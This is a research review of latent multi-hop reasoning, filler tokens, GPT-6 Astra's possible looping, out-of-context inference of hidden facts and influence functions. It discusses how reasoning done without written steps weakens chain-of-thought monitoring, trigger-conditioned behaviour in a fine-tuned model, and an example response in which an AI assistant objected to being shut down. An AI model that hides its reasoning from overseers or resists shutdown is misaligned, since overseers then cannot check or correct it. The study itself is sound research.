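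The two facts in a sum don't depend on each other, so a model can look up both at once. To name the element, it must finish the sum and then do another lookup. Greenblatt found that models were generally better at adding several recalled numbers than at following a chain with the same number of hops. When Gemini added six recalled numbers, its answer was within 10 of the correct total about 75% of the time, although the typical total was 288.

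### Two, three and four hops

Greenblatt's main test links facts through numbers, as in the question leading from Tesla's age at death to radon. To answer one three-hop question, a model must recall Michael Faraday's age at death, add 1900 to get a year, and work out when the winner of the best-actor Oscar for a film of that year was born. Guessing should rarely work, because each step has many possible results. Consistent with this, Claude Haiku 3.5, a small older model that is presumably decent at guessing, did very badly even on two-hop questions.

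| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler tokens | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler tokens | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops, a steeper fall than expected from the other results. If Gemini's first lookup almost never fails and each further hop succeeds 60% of the time, Gemini should answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of three-hop questions, close to the 34% observed, and about 22% of four-hop questions. The model may run out of layers, but the four-hop questions also use a different mix of facts, which may make them harder.

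The Gemini figures are less certain because Google provides no way to switch off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt showed it 20 worked examples, started its answer, and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The service he used to reach Gemini might sometimes have failed to pass the reasoning on. He puts the chance that this seriously inflated the scores at a bit less than 10%. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions is evidence against hidden reasoning, which would have helped there too. He also limited each response to 20 tokens, which leaves little room to reason, and removing that limit hardly changed the results.

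### What a model does with filler

Filler tokens are text unrelated to the question. Greenblatt's filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. The model runs all its layers at each of these tokens, and later tokens can use the results.

In an ordinary transformer, this lets the model do more computation in parallel, but the number of layers still limits the longest possible sequence of steps. A result that appears in layer 20 at one token can only affect layers above 20 at later tokens. Writing a step out removes the limit on steps, because the model processes the new word starting from its first layer.

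The filler could still be helping in some unrelated way, such as by making the model respond more carefully. To find out, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, examined the internals of two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The table shows accuracy without filler and with a well-chosen amount of it.

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a recalled number to a given one | 54% → 72% | not tested |
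| Add two recalled numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a certain letter of a name the model must look up | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a chain of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler dots worked about as well as numbers or the alphabet. Counting in scrambled order helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the model uses the filler to work on a question it has already read.

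The researchers then applied the logit lens while DeepSeek added two recalled numbers. The first number was most readable early in the filler and the second later. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing. As in Biran and colleagues' experiments, the model often failed even after recalling the information it needed.

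To check that these states affect the answer, Brauer and colleagues took 500 pairs of questions in which the model had to add the same given number to different recalled facts. They copied only the states at the filler tokens from the first question into the second. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of all possible tokens, and it became the model's actual answer in 13% of cases. The model evidently uses what it computes over the filler, but it also draws on the question directly.

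Where the model stored a number mattered too. In one version of the two-number task, copying just the 12 positions where the first number was readable had 93% of the effect of copying all the filler. Copying the other 41 positions had little effect.

In the equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers with filler as without it, only spread over more tokens. When the model wrote its steps out, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. This suggests that filler doesn't act as a hidden chain of thought, which fits the argument about depth. However, the comparison is visual and covers only one task, and all four tasks have intermediate results that are easy to name. The pattern could be different for vaguer kinds of reasoning.

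### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much better at taking steps without writing them out than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 questions and asked each model every question at least 20 times, for a total of 540 answers per model. The prompt required the final answer as the first token, and OpenAI's software recorded zero reasoning tokens every time. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question.

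One question asks for the most famous physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. Astra was right in all 20 attempts and Sol in none. (Subramani keeps the answers off the discussion page so that future models don't learn them from it.)

The most informative question is a long chain that Subramani shortened one step at a time. The model must identify the city where Albert Einstein was born, the longest river through it, and the national capital farthest downstream on that river. That capital's airport is named after an inventor. The model must then count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number.

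| Where the question starts | Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |

By a simple count, the full question takes six steps and the last version takes three. Astra's accuracy rose from 20% to 100% when the geographical steps were removed, which suggests that it had not been ignoring the geography. A model might otherwise find the right airport without those steps, because few airports are named after an inventor.

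The results at the two ends of the table are the clearest. Chance could easily produce the difference between 62% and 70% in 50 attempts. Astra's 20% on the full question may also be partly luck, because most surnames have four to ten letters, and a model that picked at random from the seven corresponding elements would be right 14% of the time.

Subramani estimates that Astra can answer questions with four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can manage two or three. This is an impression from 24 handmade questions, and repeating a question 20 times only measures how reliably a model answers that one. Subramani had suspected that Astra did well on other tests because it had seen the problems in training, which is much less likely here because the questions are new.

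Two other tests from the same month show a large jump. *Recurrent KV Cache Sharing May Undermine the Bounded Depth* (Baert, 2026) tested models on random sequences of small calculations, in which each line changes one of four variables, and asked for a final value. Astra could handle sequences about four times as long as Sol and seven times as long as GPT-4 before accuracy fell to half.

Baert then noticed that Astra could predict the result of some long calculations without doing every step, apparently by using statistical regularities. Integer division, for example, tends to produce small numbers. New versions of the test used only operations that can produce any value, such as swapping two variables. All the models did worse, but Astra still led the others by a factor of about three. Baert also tried Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, but Anthropic's systems blocked the requests as possible attempts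 at reverse engineering.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 tests. In one that requires up to ten lookups in a row, Astra got all 1,000 questions right, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. Astra managed far fewer steps on Subramani's questions, probably because it had to recall the links itself, whereas the lookup test supplies them in the prompt.

The researchers also estimated how long a person would need for the tasks Astra gets right half the time without writing out any steps. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. That guess depends heavily on judgement. Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the tests, so the researchers added ten imaginary tests of very long tasks and assumed Astra would score zero on them. This lowered one estimate from 150 minutes to about 19.

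Astra also still benefits from filler. On competition mathematics, 500 filler tokens raised its score from 77% by about 12 points.

### Whether looping explains the jump

Two days before Astra came out, the technology publication The Information reported that the model uses looping, or repeated passes through the same layers. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited Astra's use of looping. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in its current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

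OpenAI hasn't published Astra's design. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka thinks it very likely uses some form of looping, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers. He expects that better training methods and data account for most of Astra's improvement. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses that the model makes three or four passes through a stack of layers somewhat shallower than GPT-4's.

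Subramani suspects that looping helps a lot even when the total depth hardly changes. Each pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers, and it hands the next pass a hidden state, which can hold far more information than one written token. The experiments on small networks support this, since running four layers twice worked where eight different layers failed.

Subramani reports that OpenAI's explanation is simply that Astra is more intelligent. Subramani finds this unsatisfying, because something specific must let the model do more lookups in a row. Greater intelligence could instead have improved the reasoning that the model writes out.

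A factor of two may also be a bigger change than it sounds. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that 1.3 times as many layers double the length of task a model can do without written steps. Taken at face value, twice as many layers would multiply that length by

2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6.2

Going from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 is a 5- to 13-fold increase. A factor of 6.2 would take 3 minutes to about 19, so it could account for only the low end. This check is rough because the estimate comes from open models that also differed in other ways, and it is for additional layers, while repeated layers probably help less. Pachocki also compared Astra with GPT-4, and the depth of GPT-5.5 isn't public.

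*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a looped transformer can tell whether a path connects two points in a network if the number of passes grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Doubling the passes therefore squares the length of input the model can handle. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may never produce them.

Baert raises another possibility, that Pachocki's figure describes the depth for one token and not for a whole text. Some looped models save memory by letting the first pass at a new token read states from a late pass at earlier tokens. Results could then return to the early layers without the model writing anything meaningful, and the sequence of steps could grow with every token, including filler. Nothing public shows that Astra works this way. One reader replied that if it did, OpenAI's statements would border on lies.

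Looping can't be the only way to improve, because Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score was six times GPT-4's months before the reports about Astra. Looping is a plausible cause of part of Astra's jump, but outside evidence doesn't show how large a part. Only OpenAI could test this directly, by training the same model with and without looping and giving both versions the same questions.

OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because the new model can solve problems with fewer written steps.

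### Small models with the facts in front of them

Smaller models perform very differently. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, then tested them with prompts of seven short sentences. Three sentences give people's birth years, including Ann's. Three more each say that someone else was born in the same year as one of these people, for example that Bob was born in the same year as Ann. The last sentence prompts the model for Bob's birth year.

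Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the transformers with 8 billion weights did clearly better, at about 50%. If they guessed whenever they failed to work out the answer, they worked it out for

(50 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3) ≈ 25%

of the questions. Even that advantage mostly disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt. The same models could repeat a birth year stated in a short prompt at least 99% of the time, so the extra hop was the problem.

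This kind of task is easy for larger models. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for every lookup and repeated the problem, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. *ImplicitHop* reports similar results for two hops when the facts are in the prompt.

Size probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions when the facts were in the prompt. It has about as many weights as Allen-Zhu's largest models, but Meta trained its close relative, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 15 times as much text as those models. Allen-Zhu also tested his models straight after pretraining, without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason. He thinks this later training mostly sharpens skills a model already has, and he recommends mixing simple two-hop examples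 into pretraining from early on.

### Why large models succeed where controlled studies fail

Small networks fail to combine facts they learned separately, and GPT-4o also failed when Balesni and colleagues taught it made-up facts about Russ, Hay and Showing. But models like Gemini 3 Pro and Astra combine real facts that no document is likely to have connected.

One explanation for current models' success is that they have had more practice. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* found that small models could only answer two-hop questions about people who had appeared in text that combined facts. Large models have been trained on far more combinations, but probably not the ones in Greenblatt's test, since nobody writes about Tesla's age at death and radon together. Exposure can therefore explain these successes only in a looser sense. Hay appeared in very few facts,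 but a number such as 86 appears in a great many, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the starting point, which would favor representing it in a form that works for both.

This looser version fits the finding that Llama 3 8B could combine an invented fact about Nadia with a real one about Scala, but not two invented facts. The model had the same number of layers both times, so a lack of computation can't explain the difference.

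But practice doesn't explain why filler helps. Gemini's accuracy on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34% with filler, although its weights stayed the same. It must therefore have already had the necessary facts in a usable form in many of the cases where it failed without filler. More computation is the natural explanation for that part of the gain, and the transplant experiments on DeepSeek show that such models do use the extra tokens. Computation may also explain part of the difference between Astra and Sol, which presumably learned from similar text, but OpenAI changed too many other things between the two models for the comparison to isolate the effect of computation.

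Undetected shortcuts must account for some correct answers, as Baert's discovery about Astra's arithmetic shows, but they are unlikely to account for most. Greenblatt's upper limit for the success rate of always giving the most common answer is 5%. If Gemini guessed correctly that often when it failed to combine the facts, it would still have combined them in about 58% of the two-hop questions, compared with its measured score of 60%. The same correction cuts GPT-4's two-hop score from 9.7% to about 5% and its three-hop score to zero. A more specific shortcut could succeed more than 5% of the time, but it would have to connect almost unrelated facts and stop working at four hops.

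The evidence therefore favours practice and computation together, with shortcuts adding a little. A model must store its facts in a form that a later step can use and have enough layers left to take that step. Teaching a model as strong as Astra the invented facts about Russ and Hay in separate documents would help show how much practice matters. If it then named Showing immediately, more computation or a better design would have overcome the lack of practice with Hay. If it failed, as GPT-4o did, its success with real facts would depend much more on how often they had appeared in its training data.

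## Inferring a hidden fact from scattered evidence

Answering a two-hop question requires combining two facts that a model could learn separately. A model can also learn something that nobody could work out from any one document, such as a coin's bias when each document reports a single flip.

*Connecting the Dots* calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning. Researchers generate documents that depend on a hidden value, z, without stating it, and fine-tune a model on them. They then ask the model a different kind of question, one it can answer reliably only if it has learned z.

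### How distances identify a city

The hidden identity of City 50337 is Paris. Each training example gave its distance or compass direction from another place, usually one of 500 known cities. All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't just infer the answer from nearby cities. The researchers shifted each distance by a random amount of up to 200 km, converted half the distances to miles, and rounded to the nearest hundred.

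Suppose one example puts the city 16,900 km from Sydney. Because of the noise and rounding, the true distance could be anywhere between 16,650 and 17,150 km. The possible places form a ring about 500 km wide, which covers 1.8% of the Earth's surface. A second example puts the city 6,000 km from Kinshasa. The two rings cross in two patches, each about the size of the United Kingdom. One is in the Atlantic, north of Brazil, where there are no cities. The other contains Paris, but also Brussels, Lille and Orléans.

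More distances shrink the patch. If n of them come from roughly the same direction, and we ignore the rounding, the strip of places that fit them all has an average width of

800 / (n + 1) km

This is 400 km for one distance, 100 km for seven and 8 km for ninety-nine. The full calculation also includes how plausible each city was before any evidence arrived:

P(city | distances) ∝ P(city) × P(d₁ | city) × P(d₂ | city) × …

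The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and each d is one reported distance.

The starting plausibility, P(city), mattered a lot. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 tended to answer Istanbul, even when the researchers added distances to nearby Turkish cities, so they used five famous cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. After training, GPT-3.5's predictions of new distances were still off by an average of 283 km, so it was using the data much less precisely than it could have. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling it from a small French city. It probably settled on Paris partly because no other city in the area is as famous.

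### Five kinds of hidden fact

The city task was one of five:

| Task | One training example | Hidden fact | Typical test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney | City 50337 is Paris | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Coins | Coin KLS landed heads | KLS lands heads 70% of the time | Is KLS more likely to land heads? |
| Functions | f(19) = 6 | f divides by 3 and rounds down | What is the definition of f? |
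| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no function named | Every example uses either x − 1 or 3x | Which functions were possible? |
| Parity | X1 + X2 + X3 + X4 is odd | The value of each variable, 0 or 1 | What is X2? |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on all five tasks and GPT-4 on four of them, leaving out the functions task because it would have cost too much. Both models are now several generations old, so the results show what was already possible in 2024 but don't establish an upper limit for current models.

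A model might answer "Paris" just because it often answers "Paris". For most open questions, the researchers therefore used a baseline: how often the model gave the same answer when they asked about other codes. If a model always named one of the five cities but its answers were unrelated to the codes, it would be right 20% of the time, and its baseline would also be 20%. For multiple-choice questions about cities, the baseline was the untrained model's score.

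GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. When asked to pick a local food, with four wrong options from neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%. That question takes two steps, and the fact needed for the first, the city's identity, appeared in no document. But the model had a large hint. In both training and testing, a standing instruction told it that it worked for a GPS company that gave real cities code numbers, so it never had to discover that the codes stood for cities.

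GPT-3.5 was trained on 19 functions with random names, one input-output pair at a time. A single pair such as f(19) = 6 fits many functions, including "subtract 13". The model could write correct code for most of the simple functions and, in a separate run, for additions as unusual as x + 883. It could also find x from f(x), although it had only been trained to find f(x) from x. This is consistent with the reversal curse because a model that has identified "subtract 1" already knows how to undo a subtraction, whereas nothing in its earlier training leads from Daphne Barrington's film back to her name.

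In the parity task, each example stated whether a sum of four to six variables, drawn from a set of eight, was odd or even. Each variable was 0 or 1, so if A + B + C + D is odd and A + B + C + D + E is also odd, E must be 0. The task therefore calls for deduction from many documents. GPT-3.5 gave the right values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The task is made a little easier by sums in which a variable occurs more than once. In A + A + B + B + C, the pairs cancel and the example reveals C. If the researchers drew the variables at random in the way they describe, about 6% of the examples revealed a variable this way.

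GPT-3.5 could usually tell which side a biased coin favoured, but not whether a coin was biased at all. GPT-4 did well at both. It was harder to tell whether a coin landed on its favoured side 70% or 80% of the time, which takes at least 122 flips to determine with 90% reliability. Every model preferred the answer "80%", whichever was true, but models trained on the 80% coin preferred it more strongly. The researchers could tell which coin a model had seen from the strength of this preference in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and all 8 for GPT-4. The models had therefore retained information about the coin that their preferred answer didn't reveal.

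In the mixture of functions task, the model had no name to attach the hidden fact to. It learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but did poorly when it had to pick both functions correctly from a list of five. It still scored above the baseline, so a model can infer a hidden fact without a name for it, though having a name helps.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on average in all four tasks both models attempted. In the city task, it had also learned the training data better, with an error of about 180 km on new distances. In the other three, it predicted the training data no better than GPT-3.5 but was better at answering questions about the hidden facts behind the data.

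### Using a fact without being able to state it

Small changes to a function greatly affected how often GPT-3.5 defined it correctly. It gave a correct definition of x − 1 about 65% of the time but almost never of x + 5, which it often defined as x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3. It did worst on functions that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2.

In an online discussion of the paper, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues reported a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well models calculated a function for inputs outside the training range and how well they defined it. One model gave the right output for 1.75x on 82% of such inputs, but when asked to define the function, it gave multipliers ranging from 1.5 to 15.72. Its outputs matched the true function much better than they matched its own definitions, so it evidently wasn't calculating by looking up a definition and applying it. A wrong definition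 is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't learned a function.

With coins, the models instead exaggerated the bias. Models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time predicted heads with a probability of about 97%, and for a 70% coin they predicted about 82%. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that training a model to be a chat assistant may have made its probabilities too extreme.

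Combining two hidden facts was harder still. The researchers gave the model practice combining eight of the functions and tested it on the others. It beat the baseline by 20 percentage points when adding or subtracting the outputs of two functions, but by only 6 when applying one function to the output of another. Similarly, with real facts, Claude Opus 4.5 was much better at adding two recalled numbers than at using a result to look up another fact.

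### The same examples in the prompt

The main evidence that GPT-3.5 inferred the city during training is that it could not identify the city from examples in its prompt. It also failed on the coin and parity tasks when prompted this way. On the two function tasks, it did better than its baselines but worse than after fine-tuning. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 200 made little or no difference.

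The comparison between fine-tuning and prompting was unequal, because fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples. But a shortage of data can't explain all of the difference. Two hundred flips are enough to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 95% reliability, and far fewer will show which side a coin favours. The model's age is a bigger weakness in the comparison. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, identified cities from its prompt better than GPT-3.5 had, but not as well as a fine-tuned model. GPT-6 Astra can take several steps without writing them out, so it might solve some of these tasks from the prompt alone. If so, the argument that the inference must happen in training would no longer hold for models like it.

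Attempts to repeat the fine-tuning results on other models have had mixed success. The original researchers got similar results for parity with two Llama 3 models, using 12 times as many examples. Atticus Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, tried the city and function tasks on Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion weights. The model learned almost nothing it could use in the test questions when training adjusted all its layers, but when training adjusted only one, it learned the function 3x + 2 well and had some success at identifying Tokyo. The effect isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but it depends heavily on how researchers train the model.

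### Tendencies that no example describes

The hidden fact can also be about the model itself. In January 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training models to choose the riskier option in financial decisions, using examples that never mention risk. When asked about its attitude to risk, a model trained this way describes itself as risk-seeking.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of Betley and colleagues' experiments on open models with 9 to 32 billion weights. A model trained on risky choices reported its preference for risk in every test response. One trained to write insecure code reported this in 82% of responses. In the third experiment, the model learned to steer a conversation to get the other person to say a particular word. Its answers fitted the word 72% of the time for "ring"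 and 68% for "spring".

A model might guess some of these answers correctly. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter test by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for each attribute of an option. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from a general idea of how AI systems behave. The models could still report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own decisions.

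Models know much less about their ordinary tendencies. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models from six companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They measured behaviour such as giving in to a user's mistaken objection, and asked the models to predict how often they would do it in different situations. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had a correlation of just 0.04 with what they did. Seeing the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but the models did about as well (0.28) when asked about capable AI agents in general instead of themselves. The successes in fine-tuning may therefore depend on thousands of consistent examples, which models rarely have for their ordinary habits.

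In December 2025, Betley and colleagues extended the idea from single tendencies to whole identities. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) summarizes their finding that a model that had learned to answer with 19th-century names for birds began to act in other ways as though it lived in the 19th century. They also found that training a model on harmless biographical details that together point to one person can lead it to adopt that person's identity, although no example gives the name. The logic is the same as with the distances, since many people fit any one detail but very few fit all of them.

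But it is hard to predict what a model will conclude. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5 to prefer sports teams from the American South and another to prefer teams from coastal states. If the models had inferred what a typical fan is like, the first should have become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, both models' political answers changed in much the same way. Both supported gun rights more than the original model did, and both often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0 out of 9, where the original gave it 5. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions or become less coherent. With fewer than 100 training examples each, they may also have had too little evidence to infer a region.

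### Which chatbot gave these answers

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model could read a description of a chatbot and then act like it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tests whether a model that has read such descriptions can do the reverse and infer which chatbot produced the behaviour it is shown.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross answers only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data included no examples of the chatbots talking. The researchers then filled the prompt with answers in one chatbot's style, as though the model had written them, and asked the model its name.

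GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any answers and at least 84% of the time after seeing one or more in German. The German answers only raised the odds from about 1 to 1 to at least 5 to 1. GPT-4o failed to identify the other two chatbots, and answers full of vowels even made it less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed to identify any of the three.

A second experiment put the behaviour into training as well. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o over seven rounds on answers in which a growing share of the words began with vowels, from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. A copy already trained on the descriptions used such words half the time after four rounds, while a copy without that training took all seven to reach the same level. The descriptions had made the behaviour easier to learn, much as Pangolin's description helped an earlier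 model learn that reviews in German earned more.

It is less clear that the model learned faster because it had worked out that it was Axolotl. It called itself Axolotl more often at first, but the rate fell steadily after the second round and was below its starting level by the sixth, even though the behaviour was still getting stronger. The model may have been forgetting the name as training went on, or the descriptions may have helped in some way that didn't involve the name.

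The paper proposes two mechanisms. The model could make a two-hop inference, first recognizing the behaviour as "answers in German" and then looking up which chatbot does that. Or the chatbot's name and description could have such similar internal representations that German text activates both. Asking which chatbot would *not* have written these answers could help separate the two, because a simple association would still favour Pangolin.

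### One vector for every input

Wang and colleagues looked for what fine-tuning changes inside a model when it learns a hidden fact. They used LoRA, a method that keeps a layer's original weights W fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B. Leaving out a constant, the layer's output for an input x changes from Wx to

Wx + BAx

The last term is everything that training has added, and in principle it can be different for every input. Wang and colleagues compared it across 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson. In almost every pair, the two additions lay along the same line. Fine-tuning had come close to adding one fixed list of numbers, v, whatever the text was about:

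new state = old state + v

On the tasks about cities, functions and risk, training v directly without LoRA worked at least as well as fine-tuning had.

Their explanation is that the model already has a representation of caution, say, or of Tokyo, and already uses it to answer all kinds of questions. Training only has to find a v that pushes the model towards that representation. When Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the vector from a model trained to play safe, the ten highest-ranked words included "cautious", "lowering" and several foreign words for "reduce". ("Clarinet" was also among them.)

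Bozoukov and colleagues extended the result to insecure code and the word game. The table shows how often a model's answers matched what it had learned to do.

| What training could change | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| One layer, with the smallest possible LoRA | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One vector, trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

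With the smallest possible LoRA, A is a single row of numbers and B a single column. Ax is therefore one number, and the addition always points along B, so finding a single direction there is guaranteed and isn't evidence. The last row is better evidence because that vector is the same for every input. Wang and colleagues' LoRA could have used up to 64 directions, so its design didn't guarantee their finding either.

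The vectors were specific to each task. One trained on insecure code produced matching answers about risk only about 10% of the time, so the models don't seem to have a general ability to observe themselves. A simpler explanation is that the same push towards risk changes both a model's choices and its answer to "risk or safety?". The model could then describe its choices correctly without examining them. This explanation is less convincing for Plunkett and colleagues' models, which reported several random numbers.

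### What the vector leaves unexplained

For cities and functions, Wang and colleagues added the directly trained vector only at the code name, so it was not really the same for every input. One vector was enough for one city at a time, but each model in *Connecting the Dots* learned five cities at once. No single vector could turn one code into Paris and another into Tokyo, so the model must have added something different for each name. The same applies to the four coins and the eight parity variables, which Wang and colleagues didn't test.

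A vector might explain how a model stores the value of X2 in the parity task, but not how training found that value. Moving a code name closer to Tokyo improves many distance predictions a little, so training can find the location gradually. But changing one variable in a parity sum switches the result between odd and even, and whether that improves the prediction depends on whether the other values are already right.

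Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Surprisingly, a fixed vector could produce this conditional behaviour almost perfectly, probably by changing how strongly the model attended to the trigger. But neither the vector nor LoRA let the model report that it had a trigger, so the experiment can't explain how a model might infer that it has one.

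Researchers can also use the difference between the model's states for "London" and for "City 12345", which works if they add it in an early layer. But the learned vectors had little in common with that difference, or with one another when training started from different random numbers. Many different vectors seem to have the same effect, and it isn't clear what they share.

### Whether this counts as inference

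In the discussion with Treutlein and colleagues, one reader doubted that "reasoning" was the right word. The reader argued that a model can already represent "x − 176", write it down and answer questions about it before fine-tuning. In this view, training only has to connect the name f to that idea, and thousands of small adjustments will do this without anything that looks like thought.

One of the researchers replied that models predict new outputs much more reliably than they describe the function, so learning the task doesn't automatically produce the description. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a weak or partial connection between the two would give the same result. Wang and colleagues' experiments support the reader's picture fairly well for a single city, function or tendency.

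Even so, the conclusion depends on the data. Distances from Tokyo and distances from Paris lead to different answers, and no single document determines either one. This counts as inference under Evans's definition, which allows the reasoning to take place during training. But the inference is limited, because training picks out an idea that the model already has. When the right idea is less familiar than a nearby one, as Ankara is less familiar than Istanbul, the model can learn the wrong one despite the evidence.

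Another reader was more worried that hidden facts could build on each other. Once training has connected f to a function, later training could use f as part of something more complicated. After enough rounds, a model might hold ideas that no document contains and that nobody knows to ask about. The closest test in *Connecting the Dots* required GPT-3.5 to apply one learned function to the output of another. The model had only a weak ability to do so, but we can infer little from that about how far a current model could go.

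## Tracing, correcting and removing inferred knowledge

Suppose someone wants to ensure that a model can't output the name of the person who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. They could delete every training document that mentions both Swift and the winner, Camilo José Cela. A model trained on the rest could still infer the answer from separate documents.

A model may still have inferred a conclusion even if a search of its training corpus finds no statement of it. Searching for the premises only helps if the searcher already knows which facts lead to the conclusion, and there are far more possible chains of facts than facts. For an inductive conclusion, there may be no single premise to look for, since no one distance from City 50337 to another city is enough to identify it as Paris.

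The obvious alternative is to question the model, both with and without letting it write out intermediate steps. But a wrong answer is only weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. GPT-3.5, for example, correctly calculated functions that it couldn't define. Researchers can also try to trace an answer back to the training documents that produced it.

### Influence functions

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a model's answer would change if one training document had counted for slightly more. Training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average loss L over N documents. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, consider giving one document, z, a small extra weight ε. The best weights are then

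θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Let f be the quantity of interest, such as the log probability of "Cela". The document's influence is the rate at which f changes as ε rises from zero:

influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The symbol ∇ stands for a list of how fast a quantity changes with each weight. The formula compares the weight adjustment that would make the document easier to predict with the one that would make the answer more probable. H, the Hessian, accounts for how much each adjustment would worsen predictions on the rest of the training data.

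For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, which is its guess at some number, and a document that reports x has the loss ½(θ − x)². If 100 documents report numbers that average 50, training sets θ to 50. H is 1 here, so a document that reports 70 has an influence on θ of 70 − 50 = 20. Adding a second copy of that document means setting ε to 1/100, which should raise the guess by 0.2. Retraining with the extra copy would actually raise it by 20/101, or about 0.198.

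The estimate is much less accurate for a language model. Nobody can compute H exactly for billions of weights, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat the result as describing small changes near the final weights. They expect it to miss larger reorganizations during training, which probably include the shift in small networks from memorizing facts to combining them.

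Induction also makes tracing harder. If 1,000 distances contribute equally to identifying a city, each has only 0.1% of the total influence, so none will stand out in a ranking.

### Documents that supply a premise but not the answer

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to models with up to 52 billion weights. In one test, the model had to give the name Zorald Pfaff to complete a sentence about the first president of the invented Republic of Astrobia. They wrote possible training sentences and estimated the influence of each. Reworded sentences kept their influence as long as the name came after the description. Sentences without the name had almost no influence. Sentences that put the name first had no more influence than the name without the description, which fits the reversal curse.

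A document that doesn't contain the answer may still matter. The Astrobia result doesn't rule this out, because the question takes one hop and a sentence with the name removed isn't a premise for anything. For longer responses, the largest model drew on documents that shared little wording with its output. For a response in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down, one of the most influential passages was a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. For a model with 810 million weights, the top passages merely shared short phrases with the response.

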